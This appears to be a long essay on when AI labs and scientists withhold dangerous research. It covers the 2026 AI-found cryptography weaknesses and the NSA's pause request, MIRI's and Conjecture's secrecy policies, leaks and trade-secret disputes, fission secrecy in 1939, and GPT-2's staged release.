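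Anthropic published the papers that evening, with a link to an assessment by more than 20 outside cryptographers. The cryptographers found that the attack fell far short of breaking the new standards and advised everyone to keep moving to them. They also urged AI labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort had gone into each. AGMAI's request for failed attempts in mathematics is similar, but the stakes are higher in cryptography because a system that survives a serious attack deserves more trust.

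Some people thought the whole exercise was a mistake, including the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who wrote that keeping a harmless result secret for weeks had "caused unnecessary panic". Knodel mostly blamed the commentators for not waiting for the papers. Glazer has a point about the panic, but it was much easier to call the result harmless after independent experts had checked it. A few weeks for that check seems reasonable, though giving fewer hints would have been better.

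The existence of the withheld findings became public two days later. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not say what the discoveries were. It told the operators of sensitive government networks to list the algorithms they use, deal with equipment they cannot update and move faster to the new standards. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, it said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

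Anthropic's lattice papers came out the same week as the NSA's warning, and the timing misled people. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), for example, connected the two. The mistake was natural but potentially harmful, because the lattice papers were about the new standards and the withheld findings were about the old ones. Someone who confused them might have delayed the switch to the new standards that the NSA was asking for.

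The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He had learned of the attack from the Americans through classified channels and did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

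Some companies knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. On the same day as Whitehouse's briefing, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used method based on elliptic curves. Whether or not the withheld findings prompted this, outsiders were bound to read it as a clue, because it is hard to replace a weak method publicly without revealing which one is weak.

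OpenAI and Anthropic finally identified themselves as the discoverers on 5 December. In their joint statement, they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

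### The request for a pause

By then, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, the New York Times reported. The agency did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about this, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the labs to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the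 research.

The companies' statement didn't mention a pause. They said they test their models' cryptography skills to learn what the models can do before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They added that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". AFP took this to mean that the tests were continuing, which is probably right, though the companies didn't say so explicitly.

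They credited that argument to Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2012 Turing Award for computer science. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research itself. She thinks that if a finding threatens systems in use, researchers should work with governments and give people time to fix them. But in her view, codes become trusted by surviving attacks from many independent researchers, and nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few labs. If honest researchers stop, they lose the chance to find the weak codes before someone else does.

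Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, but her argument is standard in the field. It only partly fits what OpenAI and Anthropic did. They withheld a dangerous finding, as she would probably advise, but the open scrutiny she values can't begin until other cryptographers see the work. Her article also doesn't answer the fear about theft, since more research gives a thief more to steal if a lab is the only place where an attack exists.

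The disagreement therefore depends on whether an adversary is more likely to find the weakness independently or to steal it from a lab. A pause mostly hurts the defenders if independent discovery is more likely, but if theft is more likely, it makes sense to stop the work, or at least to limit it to a few people using well-guarded computers. Outsiders can't judge this well, because they don't know how good the labs' security is or how far other countries have got.

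### An earlier arrangement with cryptographers

The NSA had tried to restrain civilian cryptography before. In the 1970s academics began publishing serious work on codes, including the "public-key" methods that later protected online payments. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, wanted to patent. It lifted the order after protests, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, began seeking an agreement with universities.

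In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or ask an author not to publish, but authors would be free to refuse. A committee would advise on disputes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that the restraints were unnecessary and that people outside government needed good encryption too.

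In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper in which its researcher Ralph Merkle described new ciphers. Xerox, which had reason to comply as a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

In the 1980s academics could study whatever they liked, and the agency asked only to see their papers before publication. In 2026 it reportedly asked companies to stop the research. A professor could refuse with little risk, but AI companies depend on the government in many ways, so even a legally voluntary request may be hard for them to refuse. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models without saying much about it in public, and he compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

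The agency also has mixed motives, as it did then. Merkle's ciphers would have helped people keep secrets, including from the NSA. A newly found weakness could help the agency read foreign messages until everyone has fixed it. Nothing in the public record suggests that the NSA tried to keep the 2026 weaknesses open, and VandeHei reports that the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. Still, a lab that shares a dangerous finding only with an intelligence agency is trusting it to put defence ahead of spying.

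### Would others do the work anyway?

People usually object to staying out of a research area because someone else will do the work, and those who need to defend themselves will know nothing about it. Whittlestone and Ovadya give the usual reply that even a delay can be worthwhile if people use the time to build defences.

The cryptography findings support the first part of the objection. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have very advanced models and enormous computing power, so their success is weaker evidence of what a small criminal group could do. That gap may not last long, since Maiwald and colleagues expect models with downloadable weights to keep spreading potentially dangerous abilities within a few months of the leading models' release. A lab that holds back alone may gain the world hardly any time, but all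 the leading labs together may gain months.

Whether secrecy leaves defenders helpless depends on what they need to know. A programmer can't repair an unknown software bug, but the NSA could tell people to switch encryption systems without explaining what was wrong with the old one, because a replacement was already available. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and most people will get it through automatic updates. Still, if an organisation uses several old algorithms and can't replace them all at once, a warning without details doesn't help it decide which to replace first.

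Keeping an attack secret can protect people who use systems designed by those who know about it, while leaving others exposed. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped IBM design DES, the US government's standard cipher, revealed that his team had known about a powerful type of attack by 1974. They had strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret. DES became the federal standard in 1977, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack around 1990, so DES users were protected for about 13 years before the attack was publicly known. But in 1987 engineers in Japan published a cipher called FEAL without this protection, and Biham and Shamir broke it.

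The time gained in 2026 may be too short for many people. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to switch by mid-2027, but Google's target is 2029, the US federal deadline is 2030, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. The secret would have to be kept for about four years to cover them all. Even then, secrecy would not protect messages that a spy had already recorded to read later.

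The months of private talks also left buyers without a public warning, so a hospital that bought equipment in September may be stuck with the old algorithms for years. A vague warning in the summer might have changed its order without helping an attacker much. After the warning came, Apple, Google, Oracle, Cloudflare and others called for a faster switch, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, so companies could evidently respond without the details.

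Defenders have a harder time using a publication delay in biology, because people can't be updated automatically like software, and a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against another. The case for not starting the most dangerous work is therefore stronger in biology than in cryptography, where defenders can at least replace the systems that research breaks.

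## Working in secret

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their attacks on cryptography because of a specific danger to systems in use. In 2018 the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made secrecy its general rule, mostly to withhold ideas whose dangers it could only guess at. The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

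### MIRI's reasons

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the normal academic practice of publishing results unless there is a reason to withhold them.

Soares described MIRI's work on alignment as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. When he was ten, he couldn't understand how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, which any student can now learn. MIRI wanted equally clear concepts for what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a task.

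MIRI worried that its insights might also help people build more powerful AI, which Soares explained by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so publishing a discovery like it would not advance AI capabilities. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. Soares thought MIRI should publish insights like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but that publishing ones more like probability theory might bring dangerous AI closer. Because an idea's consequences might take five or ten years to appear, he favoured delaying publication, potentially for a very long time.

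Soares acknowledged that this argument is weaker if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work, is already close. MIRI's ideas would then hardly have time to influence how others build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was coming soon.

His second reason was that researchers who expected to share their work avoided whole areas of thought that might turn out to be dangerous, often before checking whether they were. MIRI tried closed retreats, where everyone understood that the ideas would stay private, and researchers reported that they thought more freely. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea at once and assess its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak, because it comes from the researchers'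 own impressions and a retreat differs from an office in many ways. MIRI (2020) later suggested that much of the energy at small research retreats comes from their novelty and limited length.

Soares also thought that MIRI's early ideas would help few outsiders. Machine-learning researchers had no practical use for the theories MIRI had already published, and explaining half-finished ones would take time away from research. He compared the early ideas to the notes of Michael Faraday, who needed hundreds of pages to record his discoveries about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same knowledge in a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those. But Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his notes private, he would have had to find the equations himself, so the comparison also supports sharing rough ideas with at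 least some outsiders.

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get feedback, and expected keeping secrets to take effort. It would also lose collaborators who cared about the same problems, which Soares called "a real cost and not worth dismissing". He hoped to make up for some of the lost recruitment but expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

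### What happened to the research

Two years later, MIRI reported that the private project Soares was most excited about had "largely failed". The project aimed to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by adjusting its weights in small steps. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

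Secrecy was not among the three possible causes he listed, but it could have contributed to two of them. An outside critic might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, and an outside collaborator might have helped MIRI carry the project out better. But the project might have failed just as badly in public, and there was no similar project with shared results to compare it with. MIRI had started the new research only in 2017, so it had little experience of doing the same work openly. Its leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals other people had published, so by their standards open research had not produced much better results. Outsiders could not look for the cause because they hadn't seen the work.

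Donors gave MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020, and it saw no need for its usual winter fundraiser. MIRI had predicted that secrecy would hurt its fundraising, but this was not obvious by then. Donors who already trust an organisation may tolerate secrecy that would put off new donors.

MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of research. It said it did so because alignment research was progressing too slowly and politicians and the public had become more willing to listen. It did not cite secrecy as a reason, though it planned a larger research team that would communicate better about its results.

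### Conjecture's rules

MIRI had explained why it kept secrets but not how it kept them. Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, published its internal rules on secrecy in 2022. They covered information that could speed up the arrival of AGI and explicitly excluded information that was merely embarrassing. They were still broad enough that staff were not supposed to let outsiders know that Conjecture used a published technique for faster training, because this could draw attention to the technique.

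| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every member of the project and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as all of Conjecture or another lab | Every member must agree to make it public, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Everyone | Nothing, but Conjecture cannot take the information back |

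Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed the people or groups who knew about it and any details they could discuss more freely. To add someone to a secret project, a member spoke to the project leader and then gave the other members a chance to object. If anyone objected, the "infohazard coordinator" decided. He could also veto someone everyone else had accepted, though he was supposed to do so only if he had private information about why adding them was a bad idea.

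Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the coordinator, with three named successors. He knew every secret in the company. If one got out, he decided whether someone had leaked it deliberately. A deliberate leak meant dismissal, even for senior managers. If Leahy was the suspect, the next person in line would judge the case.

Making a project secret was much easier than opening it up. Any new project that could conceivably improve AI capabilities started out secret, and if a researcher asked for secrecy, Leahy had to justify refusing. To make an existing project secret, the person proposing it had to convince only the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader. Opening one up required unanimous agreement, so a single member could block it. A reader pointed out that this rule makes a secret harder to open up as more people learn it, even though it also becomes less likely to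 stay secret.

Another reader, from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, expected the rules to cause delays. Trusted outsiders might take months to answer a question that should take days, and a busy coordinator could hold up several projects at once. The reader suggested deadlines, such as two days to answer a request to add a collaborator, and thought that two people should know all the secrets, because Leahy would otherwise have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. That seems right, and one more person adds little risk if the company chooses well.

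Conjecture paid unusual attention to the strain of keeping secrets. Most of its employees were young, many had moved from abroad, and they socialised mainly with each other and mostly talked about work, so someone on a secret project could become isolated. The company also thought that stressed people were more likely to reveal secrets. It considered giving these employees some open work, or letting a trusted friend know roughly what they were doing. It advised against telling romantic partners, because colleagues would then have to trust everyone's partner too.

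### The chance that nobody talks

Conjecture justified its access lists with a short calculation. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, the probability that all of them do is *pⁿ*. For 30 people who are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The first column of results below is Conjecture's, and the other two apply the same formula to smaller groups.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 30 keep it | All 10 keep it | All 5 keep it |
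|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 35% | 59% |

Five people who are each 95% reliable are slightly more likely to keep a secret than 30 people who are each 99% reliable. A lab may therefore gain more from telling fewer people than from finding more discreet employees.

The formula assumes that people leak independently, meaning that one person's decision to talk does not affect anyone else's. In practice, a round of layoffs could anger several employees at once, and good training could make all of them more careful. Leaks would then tend to cluster, and the chance of no leak would be higher than the table shows. At the extreme, if 30 people who are each 95% reliable always behaved alike, the chance of keeping the secret would be 95% instead of 21%. The real figure is probably in between, and the benefit of a smaller group shrinks as people's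 behaviour becomes more alike.

The calculation also leaves out time. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping the secret each year, and the years are independent too, a group of 30 has only a 22% chance of keeping it for five years, while a group of five has a 78% chance.

Dividing a company into small groups limits the damage from each leak. Suppose Conjecture has six secrets and 30 employees. One talkative employee can reveal all six if everyone knows them, but only one if a separate group of five knows each secret. Somebody in the company is still just as likely to talk. The division also leaves fewer people to discuss each idea, since 30 people can form 435 different pairs and a group of five can form only ten.

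Large labs can hardly expect something to stay secret if they tell all their staff. Even if each of 1,000 employees had a 99.9% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be only 37%.

### Commercial secrecy in 2026

The largest labs often reveal that an unreleased model exists without explaining how it works, as OpenAI did with the model behind its October mathematics papers. They get credit for the results without telling competitors how to get similar ones. They also choose when to mention a model and can keep quiet about failures they find in it.

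Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closer to full secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. It planned to build a safe superintelligence without the distraction of revenue targets or commercial products, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Soares had also hoped that working in private would help MIRI's researchers concentrate.

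When Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the chip maker Nvidia invested in SSI, all three companies refused to discuss the terms. The public knew about the deal only from an anonymous source who spoke to Reuters, according to Neowin's *Nvidia and Google back Sutskever's quest for artificial superintelligence*. SSI's website still showed little more than its launch announcement.

By July 2026, SSI had spent two years without a product or a public demonstration, yet it was worth about $32 billion, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Nvidia then announced another investment and a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. In the joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said it made the agreement after getting "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". Sutskever said the research was "worthy of scaling up", but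 the companies gave no technical details.

Nvidia's experts can judge AI research, so their interest is some evidence that SSI has made progress. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* put the investment at about $5 billion and said Nvidia would probably earn it back by selling processors. Nvidia could therefore profit from the deal even if it misjudged the research, and it would have no reason to publish what it saw.

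SSI's secrecy did not prevent speculation about its work. Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said in August 2026 that the company would launch its first language model within days, according to Globes. Globes also reported speculation that the model could update its own weights while reading a document and so retain what it learned after a conversation ended, which ordinary language models can't do. If this was right, competitors had learned which problem SSI thought it had solved. Otherwise, they could have wasted months on the idea, and SSI could not correct them without revealing something about its real work.

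### How secrets get out

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Gross, who had become SSI's chief executive, left in 2025 to join Meta's new superintelligence lab. A contract can forbid someone in his position from handing over files or describing secret methods, but he would still remember which approaches failed and could save his new colleagues a lot of time by avoiding them.

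Some companies use noncompete clauses, which temporarily bar former employees from working for a competitor. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind kept some researchers out of rival companies for months after they left, and some senior ones for a year on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone from DeepMind contacted him every week "in despair" to ask how to escape. Google said it used these clauses selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards.

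A noncompete keeps researchers from joining a rival until the secrets they know are out of date. A researcher who knows how DeepMind trains its models this spring may know little that a rival needs next spring, and DeepMind doesn't have to prove that anyone revealed anything. But a skilled person does no research for a year, which one former employee called "forever in AI". British law allows such clauses if they are reasonable. California does not enforce them, and in 2023 it extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. Some of DeepMind's British researchers have considered moving to California for this reason.

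Companies in California rely more on trade-secret law. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees. The court refused because xAI's accusations, though they fell short, were not "objectively specious", Konnath reported in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (2026). Lawsuits over departing engineers are thus hard to win, but a company that loses one won't necessarily have to pay the other side's legal fees.

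OpenAI made a similar accusation in October 2026, when it told a court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Apple was already suing OpenAI over nearly identical allegations.

Trade-secret law protects only companies that make a reasonable effort to keep their secrets. In January 2026 a federal court dismissed a claim by a user who said that OpenAI had copied "frameworks" she developed with its public AI tool. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that she had voluntarily given them to a company with no duty to keep them confidential. Under the same reasoning, an engineer who pastes secret code into a personal chatbot account could weaken an employer's later lawsuit. The law punishes theft but allows competitors to discover a method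 independently or work it out from a product they have bought, so it gives much weaker protection against a rival with good researchers.

Theft can be hard to prevent even when nobody writes the secret down. On 30 September 2026, security staff at OpenAI found a hidden recording device in a conference room, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Nine days later, the FBI arrested an engineer from the company's product team. According to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*, prosecutors say that he plugged the device into a television in a room where executives discussed confidential research, and that investigators found a second device in his bag. Prosecutors also allege that he used AI chatbots to research the company's meeting rooms and its leaders' calendars. He faces up to five years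 in prison if convicted. OpenAI had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

A recorder of this kind would defeat one of Conjecture's main precautions, which was to share secrets aloud rather than in writing. Conjecture designed its policy to prevent accidental leaks and relied on other rules to protect against spies.

A rumour can prompt a competitor to start work without revealing a method, as happened before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, and a product can reveal more. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users. But anyone could see that the approach worked, and OpenAI had said that it relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model with its weights and a description of the method. OpenAI's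 chief research officer acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. Similarly, if the invented lab with the cheap training method cut its prices to a fifth, it would show competitors that large savings were possible. It could keep its prices up and take the saving as profit, but it would then attract fewer customers.

### When physicists tried to hide fission

In 1939, physicists made the best-known attempt at an agreement to keep research secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, had found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted scientists outside Germany to stop publishing on the subject before they found out whether splitting uranium released more neutrons.

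Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, disliked the idea but went along with it. In March his group and Szilard's both found the extra neutrons, sent their papers to *Physical Review* and asked it to delay publication. Other refugees from Europe, including Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf, helped Szilard approach colleagues abroad. Patrick Blackett in Britain was willing to help and expected British journals to cooperate.

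Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had already published its own evidence for the extra neutrons on 18 March, refused Szilard's proposal. In early April it replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because news of related American work had already reached the press. The Americans gave up and published their papers. On 22 April the French group reported in *Nature* that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. The figure was too high, but it made a chain reaction look quite possible. Within days, German scientists had written to their government about the military uses of uranium.

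A single group ended the agreement, even though almost everyone else had accepted it. Szilard had asked people to give up credit for an important discovery while their competitors remained free to claim it, and he had nothing to offer them in return.

A second attempt went better in 1940, after the war had begun. That June, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, an element that led to the discovery of plutonium, and British scientists objected to the publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission before printing them. The system was voluntary, but nearly everyone complied. Authors could keep the original submission date, so they would still get credit when the journal published their work. Louis Turner of Princeton had to wait until 1946 to publish his paper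 on turning ordinary uranium into bomb material.

By then, Szilard had also persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption, probably because his graphite sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's figure might have corrected the mistake, though some German scientists already suspected impurities, and the cost of purer graphite also influenced the choice of heavy water.

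But the lack of papers raised suspicion. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to a discovery he had helped make two years earlier. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so Flerov's letter was not the government's only clue.

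Flerov could notice the change because the physicists had published so much before. An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on one subject gives competitors a similar hint, especially if they can see which of its researchers have stopped publishing. A lab that keeps everything private by default avoids this because there is no sudden change to notice. This is an advantage of a general rule over a list of forbidden subjects, though MIRI didn't give it as a reason for its policy.

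### Mistakes inside a closed group

People who don't know about each other's work may repeat it. Conjecture listed avoiding duplicate projects among its reasons for sharing information, yet it wanted to hide even the number of secret projects from anyone who didn't need to know. Two teams could therefore spend months on the same idea, and only the coordinator could notice. Separate organisations may have no shared coordinator. Soares recognised that the longer MIRI waited to release a finding, the more likely someone else was to duplicate the effort. Failed work is even easier to repeat, because a group that abandons a secret project has little reason to write it up for others.

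Closed groups also have fewer critics. The colleagues who know about a project usually work on it, want it to succeed and share many of the assumptions of the person who proposed it. Conjecture itself thought that 99% of ideas are "brain food", useful mainly for prompting other people to think, rather than solutions. When an idea is kept secret, fewer people can improve it or find the mistake in it. In the German uranium project, wartime secrecy kept foreign physicists from repeating Bothe's graphite measurement and telling him it was wrong.

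A group that claims to understand something others do not is especially hard to judge. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research "to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually lead to progress on every basic alignment problem. Two years later, he and Yudkowsky had given up on it as their main work. MIRI's researchers knew far more about the project than outsiders did, but their confidence turned out to be a poor guide to its prospects. They may have been no more mistaken than other scientists with a promising idea, but readers could not check the idea for themselves.

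MIRI at least announced the failure, when it could have quietly changed direction. A company may find it harder to admit failure, because bad news can drive away investors and staff. SSI's investors are reportedly pressing it to show progress, which gives it a reason to reveal encouraging results first.

A secretive lab can reduce these problems by letting a few independent experts examine its work in confidence. Conjecture wanted to consult outsiders before making private work public, but it would learn more by consulting some of them at the start, when they could still prevent a mistake. The experts should include people who doubt the lab's approach and gain nothing if it succeeds. Nvidia is a poor substitute for independent experts because it sells chips to SSI. If SSI released a model, customers could test how well it behaves but not whether Sutskever is right about why, so a release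 would not fully solve the problem.

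## Does withholding slow misuse?

A lab that withholds dangerous research can usually only delay its misuse, because secrets leak and other people make the same discoveries. Whether the delay does any good depends on whom it holds up and what everyone else does in the meantime.

### Who benefits from a dangerous paper

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to prevent the misuse. They begin with counterfactual possession, which means that someone would get the knowledge even without the lab's publication. If an attacker would make the discovery independently or hear of it from other attackers, publication changes little. To use a paper, attackers must also come across it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack needs, such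 as money, equipment or data.

A publication can also warn defenders or give them ideas, though it adds little if they already know about the problem. The information helps them only if an effective defence exists and is practical to install everywhere it is needed. This is easier for a company fixing its website, which can change the code in one place, than for people replacing a flawed lock on every door that uses it.

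Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since the expectation that others will publish is self-fulfilling if every lab acts on it. That rule is good for setting a field's norms but less helpful to a lab that can't influence the others.

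The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of science. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing if it also helps doctors.

### Why software flaws are a special case

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing software flaws after the maker has had time to fix them often helps defenders. Programmers can write many patches within weeks, a patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. New software flaws also appear constantly and are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find the same flaw even if no one publishes it.

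In 2019, Richard Socher, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, borrowed this reasoning from computer security to justify publishing his team's language model in full. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison holds, because misuse of AI often exploits people's habits, which are harder to change than code. For example, criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. A program that detects fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag a real person.

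Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. Researchers built Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that they could study such articles. When they filtered out the articles that Grover's detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of them.

Fixes can be expensive outside AI too. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing such a finding was normal in computer security, the field he came from.

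Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps misuse more than protection in "a significant fraction of cases". They reasoned from examples, mainly fake text and fake voices, rather than measurements. By 2026 one of the biggest worries was AI that attacks software. Patches exist for software, so the comparison with software flaws fits this part of AI better than it fitted GPT-2.

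### Why attackers of middling skill gain most

Someone who can't program gets nothing from a technical paper, and a government laboratory with first-rate researchers might have found the result anyway. The people in between gain most, because they are good enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

Who gains most from a release depends on what the lab publishes. An insight alone mostly helps strong teams that were already close to finding it. Code mostly helps weaker teams, since a strong team could write the program from the paper, and weights help people who can't pay for training. Suppose a lab published a cheap training method without code. A fraudster with a laptop would gain little, and a large government might already have something similar. A criminal group with a few engineers and some rented chips would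 gain the most. AI agents that turn papers into working code let people with less skill benefit too.

### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Given an opening sentence or two, the model could write several more coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. At first, OpenAI published a technical paper and only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million weights. It released the 355-million-weight version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

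OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from computer security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, thought the analogy useless. A researcher who finds a software flaw can warn the maker, who can fix it, but there is no equivalent maker to fix the public's willingness to believe fake news. Responsible disclosure also ends with publication, and in February OpenAI had given no date for releasing the full model. EFF argued that waiting would make things worse, because powerful groups would build their own versions while the public still didn't understand the danger.

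EFF also complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while academics could not study it. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI had published a list of possible risks but no careful assessment of them, and outsiders could not produce one without the model. EFF wanted OpenAI to at least give academics full access. OpenAI later partly met this demand by letting four research institutions study the larger versions under legal agreements.

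In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same and that OpenAI's partial release was therefore futile. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Connor Leahy, who later headed Conjecture, also replicated the model while studying in Munich. He planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

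The students could rebuild GPT-2 but had not invented it. Their success shows that withholding the model delayed people with similar skill and computing power by about six months at most. Many of the people OpenAI was worried about could not have done the same, so the students' success doesn't show that the delay was futile.

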